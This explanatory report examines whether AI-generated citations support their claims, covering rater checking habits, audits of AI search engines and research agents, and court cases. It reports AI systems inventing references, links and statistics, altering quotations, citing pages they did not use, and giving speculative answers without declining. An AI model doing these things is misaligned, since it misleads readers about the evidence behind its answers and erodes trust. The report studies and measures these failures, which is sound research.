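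These figures don't count clicks on the summaries' citations. Readers could have opened the cited pages instead of the ordinary results, but the rise in searches without clicks suggests that many opened nothing. In Xu and colleagues' audit, about 70% of the websites cited in a summary also appeared among the ordinary results on the same page, so a drop in ordinary clicks probably includes fewer visits to cited sites.

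Experiments with chatbots measure source use more directly. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues report that participants in the study with the fictional AI Theta clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time. They give a range of 10 to 28% for that study and an earlier one, both of which linked to outside pages.

Their own fact-checking experiment had a very different result. The documents were inside the task window, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every one of the eight claims. Only three people opened none. Convenience probably explains much of this, but the task also differed. Participants had to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdict, and the researchers had removed the names of the sources, so nobody could trust a document unopened because it came from a familiar newspaper, as readers may do when they see a link.

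Among participants who saw no explanation from the AI, 83% opened every document, but on average they said the evidence had informed only 68% of their decisions. A study that logged only clicks would have overstated how much the documents influenced decisions.

### Why surveys suggest more checking

People say they check AI answers far more often than they do in experiments that provide links. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. In the survey, 94.7% said they verified AI answers sometimes but not always, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

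These answers are compatible with low click rates because the survey counts people and the experiments count answers. Suppose that everyone checks one answer in ten at random. The chance that a person has checked at least once after *n* answers is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% after ten answers and over 99% after 50. Almost everyone could then truthfully report checking sometimes, while nine answers in ten went unchecked.

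The survey also covers ways of checking answers other than opening citations. The most common method was to look for more information online, followed by reviewing the sources the AI provided. The responses are also self-reported, and people may exaggerate habits that sound responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents agreed somewhat that they often double-checked answers (3.41), but also leaned slightly toward agreeing that they don't fact-check unless something seems obviously false (3.12).

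### Who checks more

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more reported using its evidence in fewer of their decisions (r = −0.29). The relationship is modest, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in reported use.

The correlation between checking and lower trust fits the theory in Ding and colleagues' study that people monitor what they don't trust. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But participants answered the trust questions after the task, in which half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Those who read the documents had a good chance of discovering the errors, so checking may have lowered their trust. The correlation can't show how much each explanation contributes.

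If trust does reduce checking, raters casting preference votes will miss a larger share of bad citations as systems improve, because they will check a system's sources less after seeing many good answers from it. Anonymous comparisons reduce this problem because raters don't know which system wrote an answer, though they can still come to trust AI answers in general.

A fluent explanation also seems to reduce checking. In the two groups that saw different kinds of written explanation, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's level of certainty. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, so this difference is better evidence of causation than the correlation with trust. Long cited answers contain a lot of explanation, which may also make raters check less.

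Whether people check sources also depends on their motives. In the survey by Warren, Eser and colleagues, 58.5% of people said they checked to make sure they had accurate information themselves, 52.2% to avoid passing on errors, and 38.9% because the subject was important. A paid rater judging answers to a stranger's question has none of these reasons, unless the instructions or the pay provide one. Visitors to Search Arena ask their own questions, so they may care more about the answers, but nobody asks them to be thorough.

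The same team interviewed eight people. One said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush, because of the extra work. Several wanted the AI to show the relevant excerpt so they wouldn't have to search the page for it.

### What a full check would cost

Suppose a research report contains 30 cited claims and a rater needs two minutes to open each source, find the passage and compare it. One report then takes an hour, and a comparison of two reports takes two hours. The two-minute figure is an assumption, but published times give some idea of the range:

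| Time per claim | Where the figure comes from | One report | Two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds | Irons and colleagues, with three paragraphs already selected | 17 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 46 seconds | Irons and colleagues, with the full article available | 23 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Assumed | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | Upper limit from the fact-checking experiment | 1 hour 52 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes |

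The times from Irons and colleagues are probably too short for a real report, because all their claims came from three articles that readers could get to know. The highest figure is too long for checking alone, because it is the whole session of 29 minutes 54 seconds, including instructions, practice and a questionnaire, divided by eight claims.

WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes on average, which is less than any of the totals for a single 30-claim report. This was less of a problem for WebGPT because its answers were short. One published example has five extracts from three web pages. If both answers in a pair had five extracts, a rater taking ten minutes would have one minute per extract, including the time to read the answers.

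In *Search Arena*, where visitors compare two answers and vote, answers to simple factual questions had 5.7 citations on average, and recommendations had 6.9. At two minutes per citation, checking both answers would take about 23 minutes for a factual question and 28 for a recommendation. Few visitors are likely to do this before voting, which takes one click.

Checking every claim would be expensive for a training project. Nakano and colleagues collected 21,548 comparisons, which comes to about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each. The same number of comparisons between 30-claim reports would take about 43,000 hours if raters spent two minutes checking each claim. At ResearchQA's rate of $25 an hour, the cost would rise from $90,000 to about $1.1 million.

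Checking a sample is much cheaper but misses a lot. In ten minutes, a rater could check five of a report's 30 citations. If three of the 30 were bad, the chance of missing all of them would be

(27/30) × (26/29) × (25/28) × (24/27) × (23/26) ≈ 57%

If 15 of the 30 citations were bad, a quick sample would have only a 2% chance of missing them all. Such a sample can therefore reveal a report with mostly poor citations, but it often can't tell a sound report from one with a few serious faults.

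### Pay, task design and spot checks

None of these studies randomly varied raters' pay or the threat of a spot check, so the effect of either on checking is unknown. The fact-checking experiment suggests that pay may matter less than easy access to the documents. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues paid a flat £4.50 for the session, so the fastest participants earned the most per hour, but most people still opened every document. But the researchers had excluded 22 people who failed attention or memory checks, which probably made the remaining group more careful than average.

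The question raters are asked may also affect how closely they read sources. In a trial run, the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. In the first three sessions, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted participants to evaluate the AI, so they instead asked whether people would use its verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim. In two further sessions, people paid more attention to the AI. Five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that raters would read sources more closely if asked whether a claim is supported than if asked which answer is better.

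A project could have some raters check support and others compare the answers as a whole. Nakano and colleagues thought that splitting their task into much simpler ones was promising but would be hard. They tried training the reward model to predict some of the raters' detailed judgments as well as the overall verdict, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. They therefore had little immediate reason to pay for more detailed judgments, even if making them might have led raters to vote more carefully.

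WebGPT's researchers reviewed new contractors' work by hand during a paid trial of a few hours. They also had every rater complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had done themselves. This supervision was especially important because five contractors supplied about half of the data. If those five had stopped reading the references, much of the reward model's training data would have been judgments made without checking the sources.

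But the supervision measured agreement, and raters can agree without reading the sources. Requiring the full procedure in 10% of comparisons doesn't guarantee that raters were careful in the other 90% either, because they could presumably see which parts they had to fill in.

A more direct test would plant bad citations in ordinary-looking tasks and count how many each rater catches. The cited pages should be on the right subject but lack the claim, since a single click would expose a dead link. The test needs a fair number of planted citations. A rater who catches 8 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could be from about 20 to 60%. With 40 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 31 to 50%. Raters would also have to mark the bad citations they find, because someone can notice a bad citation and still prefer the answer that contains it.

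## Audits of AI search engines and research agents

If raters seldom check sources, the harm depends on how often the sources fail to support the answer. Researchers measure this with audits, in which people or AI models compare a system's answers with the pages it cites. In audits from 2026, the share of supported statements ranges from 7% for one research agent to 89% for Google's AI Overviews. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from researchers counting different things.

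### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues calculated citation recall and precision as follows:

recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a citation

precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Each is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall, but almost none of its citations would be relevant. A system that cited one sentence correctly and left nine without a citation would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The F1 score combines the two measures using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

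F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the system with one good citation, F1 is only 18%. A more typical case is this short answer about the bus lane in Easterby:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The lane opened in March 2024. | 1 | Page 1 gives this date. |
| It runs from the station to the hospital. | 2 and 3 | Page 2 mentions only the station, page 3 only the hospital. |
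| Most shopkeepers support it. | 4 | Page 4 reports that 12 of 40 support it. |
| Taxis may use it. | None | Page 1 confirms this, but the answer doesn't cite it here. |

The cited pages fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Pages 2 and 3 each support only half of the sentence that cites them. Liu and colleagues count such citations if the pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does. Three of the four citations therefore count, and precision is 75%. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%.

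### How people and models check support

In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, human annotators applied Rashkin and colleagues' test of whether a statement holds "according to" its source. They read each statement in context, because an answer such as "Yes, it is wrong" can't be understood without knowing that the question was about exaggerating in a letter of recommendation. Every statement about the outside world needed a citation, even "The sky is blue", but sentences such as questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself did not.

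This took about four minutes per answer. Newer audits leave most of the work to language models, usually in four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A program or model finds the sources cited for each claim.
3. A program downloads the cited pages.
4. A model decides whether the pages support the claim.

In Xu and colleagues' example of the first step, a model took a few lines on dates, venues and broadcasters from Google's AI Overview about the 2026 NFL Draft. It turned them into 13 claims, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft is a three-day event", and rewrote each to make sense alone. It missed one fact, that ESPN would broadcast the draft. Two people checked the claims from 100 Overviews and found fault with fewer than 2% of them, but the model had missed about 17% of the facts.

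### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. In the table below, the F1 scores are calculated from each engine's average recall and precision:

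| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |

YouChat lowered the average recall because it left most of its statements uncited. The other three search engines averaged 65% recall and had almost the same F1 scores, although Bing Chat's citations were considerably more precise.

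The audit's best-known result is a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. It is based on only four data points, one for each engine, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above zero. A correlation across engines also can't show that, within one engine, the answers people found most useful had the worst citations.

Liu and colleagues think the engines differed because some copied more from their sources. Copied text nearly always matches the source, but it may not answer the question. Of the four engines, Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources' wording. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was poor.

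The annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so the effect of seeing citations cannot explain the correlation. The average rating was still 4.5 out of 5, which shows that people can find answers very helpful when almost half of the sentences lack full support. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it favor well-supported answers.

### Nine systems in 2025

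*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. More than half of the questions were about debated issues and were often phrased to favor one side, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels.

For each answer, the team built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources support it, according to an AI model. Comparing the grids gives the share of citations that support their statement, which the team calls citation accuracy. The support grid also reveals statements that no listed source supports, whether or not the answer cites anything for them. These are the results for the five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

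| | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The other three search engines had citation accuracies of 40 to 68%. *DeepTRACE* summarizes its results as 40 to 80%, a range that excludes GPT-5 web search. For Gemini, the paper gives 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text.

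The finding that 97.5% of relevant statements in Perplexity's research reports lacked support deserves little trust, because it is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. The average report had about 30 statements and six citations. At 58% accuracy, three or four of those citations supported their statements. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, a typical report had no supported relevant statement. Unless the reports varied widely, nearly all of the accurate citations must have been attached to statements that the AI model judged irrelevant.

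The AI model's judgments of support were also only moderately reliable. On 100 test cases, their correlation with human annotators' judgments was 0.62, which would mean about 81% agreement if supported and unsupported cases were equally common. The benchmark needed about 80,000 judgments, and paying people to make them would have been too expensive.

### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

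Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast to compare 98,020 claims with the pages each Overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% that no cited page mentioned, 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4% on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so although 11% of claims were unsupported, 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim.

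The reported share of unsupported claims could be too high because the team didn't download pages from social media and video sites, which accounted for 14% of the references. If those pages supported every claim judged unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. The share could also be too low. Two people rechecked only 20 of the verdicts that a claim was clearly supported, and disagreed with one. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 25%. These verdicts cover 85% of all claims, so even a modest error rate could add several percentage points to the unsupported share.

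The paper's abstract describes claim fidelity, the share of claims with support, as largely independent of source quality, which would mean that better sources alone won't fix unsupported claims. But the results include no direct test of that independence. The correlation the paper reports, 0.31 and not significant, is between fidelity and how often Overviews appear for a topic. The figures by topic hint that fidelity and source quality are linked, since the five topics with the highest fidelity (health, politics, science, business, and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. However, averages for 19 topics can't show whether the two are linked in individual answers.

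Other evidence suggests that a good answer can rest on poor sources. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), five experts reviewed answers about Iceland and the European Union before a referendum. In 35% of the 187 answers based on web search, they flagged at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Neither an answer's fluency nor how well it fit the question predicted whether its sources were sound.

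### Google's AI Overviews on medical questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support in the same Google product. In September 2026, they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a collection that OpenAI built to test medical answers, and got 3,474 usable Overviews. These contained 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point:

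| Type of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 23.8% |
| Cited but not supported | 26.8% |
| Cited, but a page was unreadable and the others gave no support | 10.9% |
| Factual but uncited | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversation | 17.8% |

The verdicts come from HallOumi, a small AI model trained to compare text with source documents. Of the cited statements it could check, it classified 47.1% as supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages cited for this advice mentioned it.

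HallOumi was stricter than people. On a test set of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1% of those that human coders considered supported, a rate called sensitivity. It rejected 90.9% of those that the coders considered unsupported, which is called specificity. Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct the result:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

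= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 56.7%

The 95% interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements. Even at the upper end, nearly a third of the cited statements would lack support.

The team also scored the answers against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The Overviews earned 39.3% of the available points for accuracy and completeness. An Overview's score had no relationship with how well the cited pages supported it (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%).

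This is evidence that an Overview's support doesn't always match its medical quality, but not that support never helps. Of the accuracy points that Overviews lost, 89% were for omissions, which a comparison with the cited pages can't detect. Each Overview's support score was also imprecise because it relied on about four statements and an error-prone model, and that noise could easily hide a weak relationship. For the shorter, simpler questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06.

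Audit results for individual statements are easily confused with results for whole responses. Xu and colleagues write that SourceCheckup, an earlier automated audit of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, found 50 to 90% of *statements* not fully supported by the cited sources. The SourceCheckup abstract gives this range for whole *responses*, which fail if a single statement lacks support. For GPT-4o with web search, nearly half of the responses were not fully supported, but only about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

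### Why the two Overview audits disagree

The audits differ most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the claims in health Overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements were supported. Google may have changed the product in the five months between the audits, but differences in their methods would also produce a large gap.

Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages attached to the statement. If an Overview cites a hospital's website for a dose that appears only on a government page cited two lines later, the claim passes Xu's audit but fails Agnoli's. Of the two, only Agnoli's method shows whether a reader who follows a statement's link will find the claim there.

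The questions were also very different. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health Overviews, all from trending searches. HealthBench questions average 44 words and often describe a patient's situation in detail. HallOumi labeled 52.2% of cited statements as supported when the physicians' list for a question had two or three points, and 46.3% when it had eight or more. But the rate was only 49.9% for short questions, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

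The strictness of the AI models probably matters too. Agnoli and colleagues cite a test in the *New York Times* in which HallOumi found support for 67% of statements in Overviews on other subjects. This is closer to its 47.1% for health than to the 89% in Xu's audit. Neither team applied the other's method to its own Overviews, so we can't tell from the published figures how much each difference contributes.

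### News answers

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of news excerpts. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, 1,600 queries in total, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. According to a summary by Einarsson and colleagues, the tools were still wrong in most tests. They often gave incorrect or speculative answers instead of declining, and some cited copies of an article on other sites.

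This tests whether a system can find where a passage comes from. A system could fail and still cite pages that support its claims, for example by linking to a copy of the article with the same text. Citing the copy is still a serious error for the publisher, which loses both credit and readers.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to ordinary questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, by the broadcasters' association AIB, describes the sourcing problems as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

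Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The study's overall figure of 31% is not comparable with the 11% of unsupported claims in Google's Overviews, because the study counts a whole answer as faulty if it has one significant problem, and it includes missing sources.

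### Research agents

In recent audits of research agents, the share of citations that support their claims depends heavily on whether partial support counts. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three AI models worked on unsolved questions in biomedicine. An AI judge examined 4,649 of their citations, all to real papers, and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it at all. A second AI judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%.

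The precision of these citations could be as low as 37% or as high as 84%, depending on how partial support is treated. Liu and colleagues count partial support only when several citations together cover the statement. But *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which presents a way to train research agents, includes a precision test that passes a source if it supports "some key points" of the statement.

*OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between whether a citation failed completely and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. A reader who finds the reasoning sound therefore can't infer that the citations are sound too.

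*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces failures in three open-source systems to the agent that caused them. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The researchers compared the reports with the pages the systems saved while working, so paywalls and later page changes could not affect the results.

Low recall can have different causes. In AI-Q's reports, only about 31% of the failures were claims that the agent's own material didn't support. In the rest, the material contained the claim, but the agent left out a citation, gave an incomplete set of citations or used notes that had none. In MS-Agent's reports, some citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious. About 95% were unsupported claims, and its main agent, which assembles the report, often attached invented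 statistics to real sources.

Hardly any of the statements in TrajectoryKit's reports had supporting citations, yet it got a similar score to MS-Agent on an automatic measure of report quality. A developer who looked only at that score could have missed the lack of support.

These failures also explain why a simple instruction can help. The researchers told AI-Q's main agent not to use uncited information, and recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing other agents' notes with the original excerpts gave almost the same gain. Neither change noticeably affected report quality. Both gains are fairly small relative to the uncertainty of about four points in each figure, so they need a larger test.

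### One answer, five scores

The short answer about Easterby's bus lane shows how far the rules alone can move a result. The table assumes that every judgment is correct and that a page with half of a sentence does not support that sentence on its own:

| Rule | What counts as supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, as in Liu and colleagues | 2 of 4 sentences | 50% |
| Precision, as in Liu and colleagues | 3 of 4 citations | 75% |
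| Citation accuracy, as in Venkit and colleagues | 1 of 4 citations | 25% |
| Separate claims against all cited pages, as in Xu and colleagues | 4 of 5 claims | 80% |
| Cited statements against attached pages, as in Agnoli and colleagues | 1 of 3 statements | 33% |

In Xu's audit, the sentence about the route becomes two claims, one about the station and one about the hospital, and both pass. The uncited sentence about taxis also passes, because page 1 confirms it. Agnoli and colleagues leave the taxi sentence out of the support rate. They also require a single page to support a whole sentence, so the sentence about the route fails.

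A system usually scores higher when an audit splits its sentences into separate facts. If the sources support 90% of individual facts and errors are independent, a sentence with three facts is fully supported only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Agnoli and colleagues left uncited factual statements out of their estimate. If they had counted them as failures, as Liu and colleagues did, the estimate would have fallen from 56.7% to about 40%. Leaving uncited statements out favors a system that cites only its safest statements.

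Pages that auditors can't read distort scores whether the audit excludes them or counts them as failures. Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of web addresses because of paywalls, dead links and similar problems, which raises the score of a system that cites many dead links. Counting such pages as failures would lower a system's score for citing a newspaper that blocks automated visitors. Pages can also change before the audit. Xu and colleagues found that only 48% of climate claims passed, mainly because many were weather forecasts that the cited sites had updated before the researchers downloaded the pages.

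AI search engines cite better on short factual questions than on open-ended ones. In 2023, average citation recall was 63.4% for Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the Oxford essay questions. The same system will therefore score higher in an audit made up mostly of factual lookups.

Errors by the judge can distort the score even when the rules are sensible. A judge with HallOumi's measured error rates would give a score of 76% to a system whose sources supported every statement and 9% to a system whose sources supported none, so a true difference of 100 points would shrink to 67.

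### Why the figures don't form a trend

These results do not establish a trend over time, because the audits covered different systems and questions and applied different rules. Support for 89% of claims in 2026 looks like a large improvement on full support for 51.5% of sentences in 2023, but support for 56.7% of cited medical statements in 2026 looks like a serious decline from 74.5% of citations in 2023.

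The BBC's results come closest to a repeated measurement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51% of AI answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a February 2025 study, compared with 37% in the later EBU study. The drop suggests progress over several months, but the figures cover all kinds of problems, not only sources that fail to support a claim. To measure a trend in support, researchers would have to ask successive versions of a system the same questions and keep the counting rules and the judge unchanged.

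## Invented references, altered quotations and sources added afterwards

Auditors can check a claim against its source only if the source exists. Language models sometimes invent sources, alter quotations, or add a source after choosing an answer. All of these can look like good evidence, and lawyers, scientific reviewers and consultants have approved texts with invented references or quotations.

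### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, based on what is likely to come next. According to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), training a model to do this favors fluent, plausible text over accurate text. A famous paper's authors, title and year appear together so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure or recent paper, the model may have no such sequence to repeat, but it can still produce typical details, such as surnames common in the field, a title made of familiar phrases, and a web address in the publisher's usual format.

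Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references without web search and looked up the 69,557 references they gave in three databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was about 42% overall. These rates are probably too high as estimates of invented references, because Naser counted near matches as invented, and 71 of 75 near matches in a follow-up check were real.

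All ten models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, as this explanation predicts. The size of the difference is unclear. Naser reports that 74.1% of the recent references and 55.0% of the foundational ones were invented, but these figures can't both be for the full collection, because only 42% of all the references were invented.

Real works also tend to recur, while inventions vary. When at least three models named the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time.

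### Why search reduces invention without ending it

A system with web search can copy a web address from its results instead of recalling it. But unless the software limits the model to pages it has retrieved, the model can still write an address from memory or combine several into one that doesn't exist.

Rao and colleagues measured how often this happens by testing links and then looking up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine. These are some of their results:

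| System | Links that did not open | Archived, so once real | No archived copy, so probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

At these rates, about 15 of the 113 links in a typical report from Google's agent were probably invented, as were one or two of the 41 in a typical report from OpenAI's agent. Newer models have replaced all of these systems, so current rates may differ.

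The column for archived pages suggests where the links came from. A search index always contains some pages that have gone offline, so a system that copies its links should occasionally cite one. Four OpenAI models with search produced a total of roughly 109 dead links, none of which had an archived copy. The models probably generated at least those addresses themselves instead of copying them from search results.

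Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). However, Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average model with search. The difference may therefore reflect Google's agent rather than research agents in general.

They also describe their rates as lower bounds, but errors can make the rates too high or too low. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, which raises the rate. If the archive saved an error page at an address that never worked, the link counts as once real, which lowers the rate.

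Models can remove most dead links if they have a tool to test them. With one, the share of dead links in final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. The tool doesn't read the page, so a model can pass the test by replacing an invented link with a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

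### Altered and invented quotations

Quotation marks signal that the exact words appear in the cited source. They should make readers more confident than a paraphrase would, because a quotation seems to leave no room for distortion. The main experiments on the citation effect did not vary quotation marks, so they can't show how much the marks raise approval. Rao and colleagues came across invented quotations but did not measure how common they are.

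A program can easily test the promise by searching the source for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, capital letters and punctuation style. Suppose the article about Easterby's bus lane contains this sentence: "Only 12 of the 40 shopkeepers we spoke to support the lane."

| Quotation in the answer | Exact match? | Fair to the article? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of the 40 shopkeepers we spoke to support the lane" | No | No |
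| "Just 12 of the 40 shopkeepers we spoke to support the lane" | No | Yes, apart from one word |
| "shopkeepers we spoke to support the lane" | Yes | No |

Exact matching catches every changed word but doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. It can also raise a false alarm if the page has changed or a scanned document contains misread letters. A program can reduce this problem by showing the closest passage in the source, so a person can see what changed.

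The last quotation is worse because it passes the test but reverses the source's meaning. A system that can only copy text word for word, like GopherCite, avoids altering the wording but can still cut a sentence in the wrong place.

If the quoted words aren't in the cited source, a wider search can show whether they come from somewhere else. In a 2025 Delaware case, *An v. Archblock*, a litigant's motion attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) reports that the court searched Westlaw, a large legal database, and did not find the quotations in any state or federal case.

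### Sources that support an answer but did not produce it

A citation can point to a real source, quote it accurately and support the answer, yet still mislead readers about where the answer came from. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from its training and cite a retrieved page that agrees. It would have given the same answer without the page.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the page, the page supports the claim, and the page had a causal effect on the claim. Audits of support test only whether the page supports the claim. Post-rationalization means finding a source for an answer the model had already formed.

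Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for pages that match it. The website in Ding and colleagues' trust experiment worked this way. Other systems retrieve pages first and cite them while writing, so the pages can shape the answer, though they may not.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers from retrieved documents:

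1. The model answered a question using five Wikipedia passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two of them.
2. The researchers copied the cited phrase, here the actor's name, onto the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. If the new answer contained the same phrase, the researchers recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

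In this example, the model cited a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address that ended abruptly with "Carl Weathers". These are the overall results:

| Passage that received the phrase | Answers that kept the phrase | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

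The researchers altered passages to fool the model, and up to 57% of those passages did. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

The random passages give the clearest evidence, even though their rate is the lowest. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with an actor's name could pass for weak evidence about the cast, but a speech by Nixon could not. The researchers also gave the model only the altered passage in the cases where it had cited one. It produced the original phrase 14 to 21% of the time, compared with 30 to 43% when it had passages it had originally cited. Neither the altered passages nor the original ones were usually enough to produce the answer.

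The test shows that this model sometimes cites a page because a few words match. It doesn't directly show that the model ignored the pages it cited correctly. Other models may behave differently.

Post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a page it didn't use, does little harm to readers who open the page and find the claim there. It matters more to readers who don't open the page. They may trust the answer because the source is reputable, even though the model didn't use that source. Wallat and colleagues suggest that systems could name "model memory" as the source when an answer comes from memory.

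### Court filings

Court filings are a useful test of professional approval because a lawyer's signature certifies that someone has made a reasonable inquiry. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI. Most of these decisions involve people who represented themselves, so the total is weak evidence of how often lawyers fail to check.

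In a 2026 Delaware case, several professionals missed fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed the brief on January 22, and the defendants' lawyers reported the errors on January 27, according to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. A junior attorney and a paralegal had checked the citations, but the signer had not verified them personally.

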